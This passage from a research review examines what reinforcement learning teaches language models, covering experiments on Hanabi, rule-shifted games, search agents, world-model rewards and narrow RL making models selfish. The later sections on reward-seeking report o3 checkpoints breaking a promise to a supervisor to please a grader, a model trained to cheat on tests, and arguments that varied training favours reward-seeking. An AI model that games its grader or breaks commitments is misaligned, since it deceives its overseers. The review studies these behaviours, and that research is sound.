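The small Hanabi model did benefit from harder training. The researchers built FIREWORKS, a set of 10,000 problems in which the model must reconstruct what players could know about their hidden cards. The original model almost never solved one on its first attempt. RL on these problems made its answers longer and raised its pass@8 on difficult logic problems unrelated to Hanabi from 0.15 to 0.37. Further RL on Hanabi raised that score to 0.61. If every logic problem were equally hard, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 2%, 6% and 11% per attempt. The model's skill at tracking hidden cards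 still didn't transfer directly to a new scaffold, so the gain on logic problems looks more like better or longer reasoning than a better model of the game.

Training on FIREWORKS also made later training easier. When the researchers rewarded card tracking and good moves together from the start, the two goals interfered and learning was slow. A model trained on FIREWORKS beforehand reached the same reward in about half as many steps. Training on a narrow task can therefore prepare a model to learn another one, even if the first skill is of little direct use there.

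### Cards and streets with new rules

The best-known claim that RL generalises better than SFT comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model combined four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets, using compass directions in training and left and right in the test. The table gives percentage accuracy under the new rules for the text versions of both tasks.

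| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

Most of the difference between RL and SFT arises because SFT made the model worse. RL added 3.5 points on cards and 11 on navigation, and the model could already navigate fairly well with the new directions. The prompts also stated the new rules, so the RL model didn't have to discover them, only to keep following instructions that the SFT model had learned to ignore.

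Later work suggests that SFT failed partly because of how the researchers used it. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, also from 2025, Lin, Sang and colleagues found that SFT models could handle new rules in a similar card game when the rules stated in the training prompts varied, and harder problems when the examples included worked reasoning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, by Jin and colleagues, reports that accuracy under changed rules rises early in SFT and then falls, and that RL then largely restores the lost accuracy, which would mean that RL mostly repaired an ability the model already had.

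### Which part of a search agent improves

Overall scores don't show whether an agent has learned more about its environment or just handles its answers better. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) separates these possibilities for agents that answer questions with a search engine. It divides the agent's work into four parts, which are reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing search queries and extracting the final answer. Either the original model or the RL-trained model can do each part, which gives 16 combinations. Each combination runs with live search and no further training.

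The Shapley value then divides the total gain among the four parts. Each part's share is the average gain from replacing the original part with the trained one, taken over every order in which the parts could be replaced. Suppose there were only two parts, reasoning and answer extraction, and the agent scored 20% with neither trained, 24% with only reasoning trained, 32% with only extraction trained and 40% with both trained. Reasoning would add 4 points if it were replaced first and 8 if it were replaced second, so its share would be 6 points. Extraction would get the other 14.

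RL raised the agents' scores by up to 32 points, but query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. If RL had mainly taught the agents how the search engine responds to different queries, query writing would probably have accounted for more. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from answer extraction. Smaller base models depended more on reasoning and search decisions improving together. Better reasoning could still include more accurate expectations about what a search will return, so the result doesn't rule out a better model of the environment.

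### Rewarding predictions of what happens next

Developers can reward an agent's predictions directly if rewarding success alone doesn't reliably teach it how its environment works. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does this with GRPO. The model first acts in the environment to collect examples. Then, given what has happened so far and an action, it reasons and predicts the next observation. For example, the observation after "go to sidetable 1" might describe a mug and a tomato on the table.

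A separate embedding model E converts the predicted observation ŝ and the real one s into vectors, and the reward is

r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ is a chosen threshold. A prediction can therefore earn the reward in different words from the real observation. To make the model concentrate on harder cases, the researchers kept only a tenth of the examples that a separately trained model could predict consistently.

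They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation, and with an 8-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench, where it acts as a customer service agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SFT on next observations | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RL on next observations | 32.6 | 38.8 |
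| RL on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| SFT on next observations, then RL on task success | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RL on next observations, then RL on task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RL on predictions improved the agents' actions, even though the reward never depended on completing a task. We would hope for this transfer from a world model, because the agent uses what it learned about consequences to choose actions. On τ²-Bench, prediction training alone did about as well as RL on task success. On ALFWorld, it was far less effective alone but added 6.9 points when it came before RL on task success. This gain was larger on tasks outside the training distribution (from 79.2% to 90.1%) than on familiar ones (from 82.1% to 86.7%), which also suggests that the agent learned something general about the environment.

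The SFT models learned from the same observations but benefited much less. SFT trained the model to write the next observation without reasoning, which probably disrupted how it chose actions. After RL on task success, its ALFWorld score recovered to almost the same level as without SFT. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning about the environment, because the model trained by RL also practised reasoning about it. Still, the gain from learning to predict first is consistent with the Rubik's cube experiments, in which training on the cube's state made later RL more effective.

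### Predicting tool outputs during RL

Another approach trains prediction and success at the same time. In Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026), researchers combine RL on the text the model writes with SFT on the outputs of the tools it uses. The combined update is

g = mean over model tokens [A ∇ log π] + α × mean over tool tokens [∇ log π]

Here A is the usual advantage and α sets the strength of the SFT. Ordinary RL gives tool tokens an advantage of zero, so a model that runs a program gets no direct training on what the program printed.

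The main experiments used Forth, a programming language that models aren't proficient in. The agent could submit code, run it on inputs of its choice and look up the documentation, but it had no access to the tests that determined its reward. Qwen3-4B reached almost the same training reward with and without prediction training, but prediction training consistently improved its performance on test problems harder than any in training. Limiting the agent to 10 turns per problem raised the training reward but left the model unable to solve the harder test problems.

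The weight given to training on tool outputs, α, mattered a lot for a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. With α at 0.05, its performance on Forth began to collapse after about 50 steps. With α at 0.005, it did better on the Forth tests than with ordinary RL for most of the run, but got worse after about 500 steps. It had seen each problem almost ten times by then, so Prime Intellect suspects overfitting, though a random failure is also possible.

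Prediction training on Forth also improved Qwen3-4B's results on Wordle, a word-guessing game. Results on other tasks varied between set-ups. In one experiment the model got better at answering questions through web search, apparently because it had learned to look things up more often. This tactic is useful but doesn't show a better understanding of the web. In a longer experiment the models with prediction training looked up documentation less often than the one trained by ordinary RL, and their advantage on web search disappeared.

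The same prediction algorithm can lead a model mainly to learn general rules or mainly to memorise, depending on what the tools return. The output of a Forth program follows from the rules of the language, so learning those rules is an efficient way to predict it, but the model has to memorise many web pages. When the researchers trained on search results, a low α at first improved performance on new questions, but performance crashed after roughly one pass through the training set. The early gain may have come partly from restoring abilities that RL had weakened, since web pages resemble pretraining text.

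### Selfish choices outside the game

RL on a narrow game can also change behaviour far outside it. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its payoff in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to defect.

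The model then behaved more selfishly on other tests, so RL evidently changed more than its moves in one game. The tests included the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, and questionnaires about social preferences and narcissism.

This change doesn't require better knowledge of the world. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model may have learned that its opponent keeps cooperating, which is a fact about the training environment. But in the Dictator Game, the other player can't respond, so the model has no reason to keep more money because of what it knows about how people respond. It chose differently between outcomes that it could presumably already predict. If RL had improved its knowledge of other people, it should have become better at predicting their choices, including generous ones.

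The disposition may also have existed before RL. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* examines this with models trained in a maze whose contents had no emotional meaning. The researchers extracted one direction for rewarded routes and another for punished ones from the models' internal activity, and found that the two were nearly opposite.

Adding the punishment direction to a model's activity during unrelated tasks made the model produce negative statements about itself, refuse, express uncertainty and backtrack excessively. The direction also raised the probability of words about failure and was similar to directions for negative emotions. The researchers interpret it as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

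The same effects appeared in the models before any maze training, and they largely persisted when SFT replaced RL. RL had therefore connected maze outcomes to a representation left by pretraining. RL could influence behaviour broadly because the model already used that representation in many contexts. This fits the elicitation view, except that RL elicited a disposition rather than a fact. These results also show why researchers should run the same interventions on the model before training.

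### Traits that spread along with success

Rewarding a model can make a trait more common even if the scoring rule doesn't measure it. Suppose half of a model's answers begin by listing the known facts. If 60% of those answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others, then keeping only the correct answers raises the share that begin with lists from 50% to 60%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If z is a trait of an answer and w is the weight that selection gives the answer, the average trait changes by

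Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w Δz]/w̄

where bars denote averages. The first term describes selection between answers, and the second describes changes in the trait within them. In the example, w is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The covariance is 0.05 and the average weight 0.5, which gives the increase of 10 percentage points. The second term is zero.

The study applied this to features inside a model during 20 steps of GRPO on school mathematics. It measured sparse-autoencoder features in layer 12 and trained only later layers, so the features' activity on any given text couldn't change. But the model wrote different text as it trained, so average activity generally rose for features that initially occurred more often in correct answers and fell for features associated with wrong answers. These changes levelled off after about three to five steps, although accuracy continued to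 improve.

A researcher who compared only the average activity of features could mistake a change in what the model writes for a change in its representations. In the distance model, a feature for "places in East Africa" might become more active only because the model now mentions nearby cities before answering. Comparing the two models on the same fixed text avoids this problem.

### Siding with the grader

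Trying to satisfy whatever scores the answers helps a model in many tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this tendency grows during RL. It uses checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is following its developers' wishes or trying to please the grader, because both kinds of model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred completing the task. They then gave both copies a coding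 task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents stated that the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when documents stated that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late model's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewards. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it broke the promise less often than the early model did, so it was not simply more dishonest.

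The researchers found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations, using neutral preferences such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader, the effect stayed flat or changed less during RL. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

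RL changed how strongly o3's beliefs about the grader influenced its actions, but these results don't show that RL gave o3 more accurate knowledge. Højmark and colleagues supplied those beliefs, and many were deliberately false. A model needs some representation of a grader to side with it, and RL may have improved that representation too. But a model could represent its grader equally well before and after RL and give it more weight afterwards.

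The trend may not occur in every RL run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it using published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL with automatically checked rewards, but the effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this single attempt which part of o3's training mattered.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

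Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes an explanation for why some traits spread during training. Its mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

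A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model starts out 100 times as likely to use a tactic specific to one environment as to use a general strategy, and each successful update multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the specific tactic is still 100 times as likely. If the same 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each specific tactic gets 10 of them and grows by about 10%. The general strategy gets all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends up about 190 times as likely as the specific tactic in any one environment.

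The example assumes that every update can reinforce both strategies equally. In practice, the model seldom samples a rare strategy, so that strategy grows slowly at first. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis with a toy model, also found that more varied training can compensate for a low starting probability. The less likely reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to win.

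Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a similar reason to expect one goal that applies everywhere: training reinforces widely applicable patterns of reasoning in more situations. It adds that patterns that are never used in training may fade.

The same argument gives some reason to expect varied RL to improve a world model, because knowing how actions affect an environment is useful in many tasks. But the argument also applies to checking one's work, looking things up and guessing what the grader will reward. Any of these, or a better world model, could raise scores on unfamiliar tasks, so broad improvement doesn't show which of them RL has strengthened.

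Tests are more informative when the strategies lead to different answers. Suppose the distance model learned from documents that its grader uses an atlas with Kampala in the wrong place. A model that relied on an accurate map would still give the true distance when a user asked, while a reward-seeking model would tend to give the distance in the faulty atlas. The reward-seeking model might even have the better map, but this would no longer be evident from its answers.
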